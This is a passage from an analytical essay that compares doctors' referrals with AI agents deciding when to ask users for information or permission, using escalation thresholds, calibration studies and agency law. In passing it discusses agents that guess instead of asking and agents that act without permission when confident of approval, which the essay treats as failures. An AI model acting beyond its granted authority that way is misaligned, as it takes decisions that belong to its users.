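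Rewarding early questions more than late ones could be a mistake, because an agent often finds a gap only after exploring the code or database. Late answers can also be valuable. On code repair tasks, agents that never learned a missing goal succeeded at least once in three tries 46% of the time. That rate was 86% for agents that learned the goal 10% of the way through and 71% for those that learned it 90% of the way through.

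Scoring an agent's finished work would account for when it asks questions, since an agent that asked too late would fail more often. *Asking What Matters* (2026) explains that this is impractical for training software agents to ask, because the developer would have to run the agent through up to 30 steps, each with thousands of words or more, to evaluate each set of questions. The result would also not show which question had helped. The paper instead scores questions on whether they avoid repetition, cover different topics, matter to the task, and are ones the user can answer. These scores take much less computation, but none of them measures whether a question came at the right time.

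### Learning the rule without knowing one's own reliability

An agent can also learn the threshold rule directly. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju trained Qwen3.5-9B on worked examples of when to escalate. Each example showed how to calculate the chance of error from a prediction's stated accuracy, multiply it by how bad an error was relative to escalating, and escalate if the result was above 1.

In the training examples, which covered hotel bookings, loans and toxic comments, an error was 2 to 50 times as bad as escalating. The trained model made the right decision in 98.3% to 100% of cases, depending on the type of decision and how the researchers described the penalties. It was also right in every case about films, a type of decision that was not in its training examples. Prompting had produced the right decision in at most 79% of cases.

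When the researchers left out the accuracy figure, the trained model was right about 84% of the time. It still did the arithmetic correctly, but it used a made-up accuracy figure, usually between 75% and 85%.

The 84% overstates how well the model decided, because some decisions are easy even with an invented accuracy figure. If an error is 50 times as bad as escalating, the model should act only when its accuracy is above 98%, so it should escalate whether its accuracy is 75% or 85%. If an error is twice as bad, the threshold is 50%, so it should act at either accuracy. But if an error is four times as bad, the threshold is 75%, and a model that always assumes an accuracy of at least 75% will almost never escalate. In these cases, the model made the right decision only 48% to 68% of the time, compared with 50% for a coin toss.

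The model had learned to use an estimate of its reliability, but not to make one. In the main test, the researchers supplied the estimate from past data, such as the share of applicants with high credit scores whose loans were approved. A coding agent choosing a database usually has no such figure.

Shaikh similarly argues, from a mathematical result, that improving an agent's calibration matters more than refining its decision rule. When an agent follows the best rule for its own estimates, its extra loss is limited by how far those estimates are from its true chance of success. The agent can learn better estimates from records of past attempts marked as successes or failures, but in Shaikh's model, halving the guaranteed limit on the extra loss takes about four times as many records.

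Those records must include decisions the agent made alone. In training, the developer can check the agent's work against known answers whether or not it asked, which avoids the one-sided feedback that doctors get. The developer loses much of this advantage after release. A user's answer to a question leaves a record, but if the agent guesses wrong and the user never notices, the error may look like a success.

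## How far the comparison between doctors and AI agents holds

Research on doctors can help to explain AI agents only if both respond to similar pressures in similar ways. The case for thinking that they do has four steps:

1. How often a delegate asks depends on its private costs of asking and of being wrong.
2. The ratio between those costs often differs from the ratio between the principal's costs.
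3. Training signals affect a model much as incentives affect a doctor.
4. A training signal that puts the wrong price on questions or errors will therefore bias a model's asking in a predictable direction.

### Private costs among doctors and midwives

The studies of capitation and fundholding suggest that payment changes doctors' referrals by a few per cent. Effort also matters. *Gatekeepers at Work* (Freeman, Savva and Scholtes, 2016) examined 16,355 births at a British hospital where midwives earned a fixed salary, so referring a patient did not affect their pay. A midwife could manage a birth alone or refer the mother to a doctor, who could use instruments or perform a caesarean. When the number of patients per midwife rose from 0.39 to 1.90, mothers with induced labour became 14.2% more likely to have a doctor-led delivery. Mothers whose labour had started naturally, who are usually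 simpler cases, became 28.8% less likely to get an epidural.

Busy midwives apparently referred patients to save time, but not necessarily out of self-interest. A midwife with two patients is less likely to manage a difficult birth well alone, and she can spend any time she saves on the other mother. Freeman and colleagues consider the results consistent with overtreatment, but some of the additional referrals may have been right.

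An employer can try to align a delegate's incentives with its own, but this is hard when it can't see what the delegate sees. Shumsky and Pinker (2003), in *Gatekeepers and Referrals in Services*, model a firm whose gatekeepers either try to solve a customer's problem or pass it to a specialist. Only the gatekeeper knows how hard each problem is and how good the gatekeeper is at solving it. They find that a bonus based only on the referral rate doesn't always produce the best decisions, and that the firm may also need a bonus based on the number of customers.

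An AI developer has an easier task in one respect, because it chooses the training signal and can test how good the model is. The reward for each question in HiL-Bench's training experiment suited a user for whom an error is four times as bad as a question. That ratio may be right for some users, but the same model serves many principals, and a ratio that suits a hobbyist's website will be wrong for a hospital's records.

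### Past scores and present stakes

The third step is the most open to objection. A doctor about to send home the man with chest pain can think about a lawsuit. When a model decides whether to ask its user about a database, its training scores are in the past, and it may have nothing to gain or lose from the decision. If so, the model has a "private cost" only by analogy with the doctor.

However, a model can favour guessing or asking without having a current stake in the outcome. If guesses scored higher than questions in training, the algorithm made guessing more common, and the model will keep guessing after the scores stop. The model that Li and colleagues rewarded for asking about ambiguous requests kept asking when they tested it without rewards. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju taught a model the threshold rule without any scores, by having it imitate worked examples. A model's "private costs"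 are therefore shorthand for the behaviour that training produced.

Past experience also partly shapes how doctors refer patients. A doctor who became cautious after missing a heart attack ten years ago may still refer readily, whatever the current risk of a lawsuit.

But a behaviour selected in training can differ from a response to a current incentive when circumstances change. If a health system doubles the fee for removing moles, a doctor can respond the same week, while a model may not respond at all until its developer retrains it. The models that Wang, Zhou and colleagues tested similarly ignored the stated penalties for errors.

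Training scores also don't determine what a model does in situations unlike those in training. Suppose the unclear requests in training are also the short ones. An agent that asks about unclear requests and an agent that asks about short ones will then earn the same score. When a firm later supplies a long specification with a missing detail, the first agent will ask and the second will guess. A doctor's incentives better predict what the doctor will do in a new situation, because a doctor who meets an unfamiliar illness can still work out that missing it might lead to a lawsuit.

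Anthropic says in a post on trustworthy agents that it puts Claude in ambiguous situations during training and reinforces the choice to pause instead of assuming. Yet Claude Code seldom asked about the gaps in HiL-Bench tasks when run with its ordinary settings. The training may not have carried over to such tasks, or the harness may have suppressed questions the model would otherwise have asked.

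In familiar situations, training signals may affect a model much more than incentives affect a doctor. The payment schemes had only modest effects on doctors, while Li and colleagues' rewards made their model ask about ambiguous requests ten times as often. Doctors are also influenced by conscience, habit and colleagues, whereas that small model was trained on one narrow task. A commercial model learns from many signals, so each one probably matters less.

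### Predicting the direction of the bias

When researchers change only one signal, models usually respond as the threshold rule predicts, as they did in the experiments with unsolvable maths problems.

Predicting how a commercial model will behave is much harder, because its developer may both penalise harmful actions and reward finished work. The thresholds that DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju measured followed no obvious pattern. The argument therefore supports predictions about the effect of a change in training, other things being equal, but doesn't show whether today's agents ask too much or too little.

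### One threshold in millions of decisions

Doctors who refer too readily may offset those who refer too rarely in the total number of referrals, whereas every copy of a model has the same bias. This is another objection to the comparison, but it doesn't apply to harm, because one patient's unnecessary referral doesn't make up for another patient's missed one.

Suppose delegates make a million decisions, and their chances of being right are spread evenly between 50% and 100%. As in the running example, the principal loses 1 for each question and 4 for each error, so the best threshold is 75%. The last column of the table shows how much more the principal loses than with that threshold.

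| Who decides | Questions | Avoidable loss |
|---|---|---|
| Delegates with the right threshold, 75% | 500,000 | 0 |
| Doctors, half at 65% and half at 85% | 500,000 | 40,000 |
| One model at 85% | 700,000 | 40,000 |
| One model at 65% | 300,000 | 40,000 |

The doctors ask the right number of questions in total, but they do as much avoidable harm as either model. An unnecessary referral in one town doesn't help a patient whom a doctor wrongly sent home in another. The table also leaves out a disadvantage of the model at 85%. People have to answer its 200,000 additional questions, and they answer less well when they get too many.

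Relying on one model is also riskier than relying on many doctors. In this example, the avoidable loss grows with the square of the distance from the right threshold, so using a model with a threshold of 95% would result in an avoidable loss of 160,000. A few doctors with that threshold would make little difference to the total.

Doctors' biases don't always offset one another either, because a law or payment scheme that covers a whole country pushes all its doctors in the same direction. The contrast with AI is therefore stronger for causes that vary between doctors, such as temperament, than for the incentives the argument starts with.

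The objection is stronger for cases that a delegate fails to recognise. Suppose a patient with a serious illness sees two doctors, each of whom overlooks one such illness in five. If their errors are unrelated, both will overlook it in one case in 25. Two copies of the same model with the same error rate as the doctors, given the same information, may both overlook it in nearly one case in five.

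A second opinion from a different model helps less than one might expect. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models' answers to multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if they had chosen wrong answers at random. More accurate models had more similar errors, even when they came from different companies.

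Kim and colleagues also simulated firms that used models to rank job applicants and interviewed the top quarter. With 20 firms, each using a randomly chosen model, about 20% of applicants got no interview, compared with 0.3% if the rankings had been unrelated. Some of the agreement between rankings is legitimate, since the firms were filling the same job and weak applicants should rank low everywhere. The study did not test whether different models fail to ask in the same cases. But DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju found that models were overconfident in 201 of 304 combinations of model and type of case, so models may often err in the same direction when deciding whether to ask.

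In *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics*, Hedden and Raghavan (2026) think the dangers of relying on a single algorithm are smaller than critics suppose. They accept that a single algorithm loses the benefit of combining different judgements. A system that combines several algorithms could recover that benefit, though they doubt this is practical. They also point out that discrimination and other faults may be easier to find and remove when every decision comes from one algorithm.

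A firm can detect a bad escalation threshold before it uses a model by testing the model on repeated cases. A doctor given the same test would get tired and remember the cases. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju used 250 cases in most of their tests, which is enough to measure a model's escalation rate to within about six percentage points. By contrast, comparing English practices' cancer detection rates reliably takes many years of records. Once a developer corrects a model's threshold, every copy of the new version has the correction.

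However, the results of a test before release apply only to the conditions tested. GPT-5.5 asked at different times in different harnesses, so a firm that changes its harness or its instructions should test the model again.

### Questions that more skill would not answer

Doctors mostly refer because they need a specialist's skill, while Claude Code, according to Anthropic's data, mostly stops to get information, access or approval. Some findings about referral don't depend on this difference. A delegate asks less when asking is more troublesome, and the number of questions alone doesn't show whether it asks too many. Delegates also tend not to hear about the cases in which they should have asked.

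The evidence that doctors learn from specialists applies less well to AI agents. GPs who worked with visiting paediatricians seem to have learned to treat more children themselves. A coding agent that asks which database a firm uses can save the answer for later work at that firm, but the answer gives it no information about the next firm and doesn't improve its general ability.

The relationship between skill and asking can even reverse. Dr Ames should refer fewer patients than Dr Bell, because Ames can recognise more of those who are well. A more capable coding agent may need to ask more questions than a weaker one, because it notices contradictions in the specification that the weaker agent overlooks. The more capable agent can also answer more questions itself by searching the firm's files. But Anthropic points out that "only the user can settle" some questions of preference or intent.

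The numerical results of referral research don't apply to AI agents. The estimate that referral almost halved borderline patients' early death rate depends on what Norwegian hospitals can do for those patients, so a software firm can't use it to estimate the value of an AI agent's question.

### Permission

Requests for permission are the hardest case for the comparison. Anthropic found that users approved 97% of Claude Code's requests to carry out an action. Under the running example's threshold of 75%, an agent that is 97% sure of approval should apparently act without asking, but a surgeon needs a patient's consent even if 97% of patients agree to the operation.

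The rule fails here because it treats a question only as a way to find out what the principal wants, while an approval also grants authority. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (2026) defines an approval as an explicit confirmation that permits a sensitive operation or extends the authority the user has given the agent. The paper also notes that permission for one step need not cover the next. An agent allowed to read a document may still lack the authority to send it to anyone.

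One way to repair the rule is to add a term u for the harm of acting without permission, even when the principal would have agreed. The agent should then ask when

c < u + (1 − p)w, which rearranges to p < 1 − (c − u)/w.

With c = 1, w = 4 and p = 97%, the expected loss from acting without asking is 0.12 plus u, so the agent should ask if u is more than 0.88. If u is at least as large as c, the agent should ask unless it is certain of approval. But nobody knows how to measure u, and many people would deny that a question could ever be annoying enough to justify acting without permission.

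Agency law, which governs people who act for others, starts from whether the agent has authority to act, not from averages. *What LLM Agents See and What Users Say* (2026) quotes a 1958 American legal text, under which an agent who "should realize the possibility of conflicting interpretations" ordinarily has no authority to act. The paper proposes a similar standard for AI. An agent told to cancel "my reservation" may do so if a complete search finds only one, or if the user has specified which one. It may also cancel and then tell the user about a second match, provided the cancellation can still be undone. Being 97% sure which reservation the user meant does not by itself give the agent authority to cancel.

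*DelegationBench* (2026), a test of when agents should ask before acting, likewise treats asking for permission and asking for information as separate choices. A model makes the wrong choice if it asks for a missing address when it needs permission to send the parcel.

Doctors rarely refer a patient only because they lack the authority to act, so studies of referral can't show how often an AI agent should ask for permission. The prediction that decision makers ask too little when asking counts against them may still hold, since an agent scored only on finished work has as much reason to skip a request for permission as any other question.

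A user can also give an agent permission for a whole class of actions in advance, whereas a dermatologist can't give a GP the skill to diagnose rashes just by authorizing it. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, recommends that permission systems separate what an agent may do from what the user asked for. For example, a standing permission to delete temporary files doesn't mean that the user wants them deleted during an unrelated task.

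### When the agent knows more than the person it asks

*Hierarchies and the organization of knowledge in production* (Garicano, 2000) describes workers who learn to solve the common or easy problems and pass the harder ones to specialists. This keeps the specialists' time for problems that need it. The arrangement resembles general practice and assumes that the person who answers knows more than the person who asks.

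An AI agent may know more than its user. If the user is right only 70% of the time, Shaikh's threshold for consulting someone fallible, q − c/w, falls to 45% in the running example. An agent that is 80% sure should not ask, and would gain nothing from the user's judgement even if asking were free. In Shumsky and Pinker's terms, the gatekeeper is better than the specialist, so it has no reason to refer a problem for the specialist's skill.

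*Artificial Intelligence in the Knowledge Economy* (Ide and Talamàs, 2023) adds AI agents to Garicano's hierarchy and gives them all the same level of knowledge. If that level is low, the most knowledgeable people spend their time helping the AI with problems it can't solve, but if it is high, the least knowledgeable people take their problems to the AI instead of to other people.

This model ranks everyone on a single scale of knowledge, so a person who ranks below the AI can't solve anything that the AI can't. *The Turing Valley* (2024) allows for two kinds of knowledge, so a person can be worse overall but still useful. Suppose an agent solves 90 problems in 100 and its user solves only 60, but those 60 include five of the ten that the agent can't solve. If the agent can recognise those ten, asking raises its chance of success on them from zero to 50%, a gain well above the 25 points needed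 to make a question worthwhile. If it can't recognise them and asks for the user's solution to every problem, it will do worse than it would alone.

A more skilled agent needs to choose its questions more carefully, and it still needs permission from people who know less than it does. The owner of a small firm may not know which database is best for a booking system, but probably knows where the firm keeps its customer records, what it can afford, and whether it is willing to move those records. An agent that asks about these things can then make the technical choice itself.
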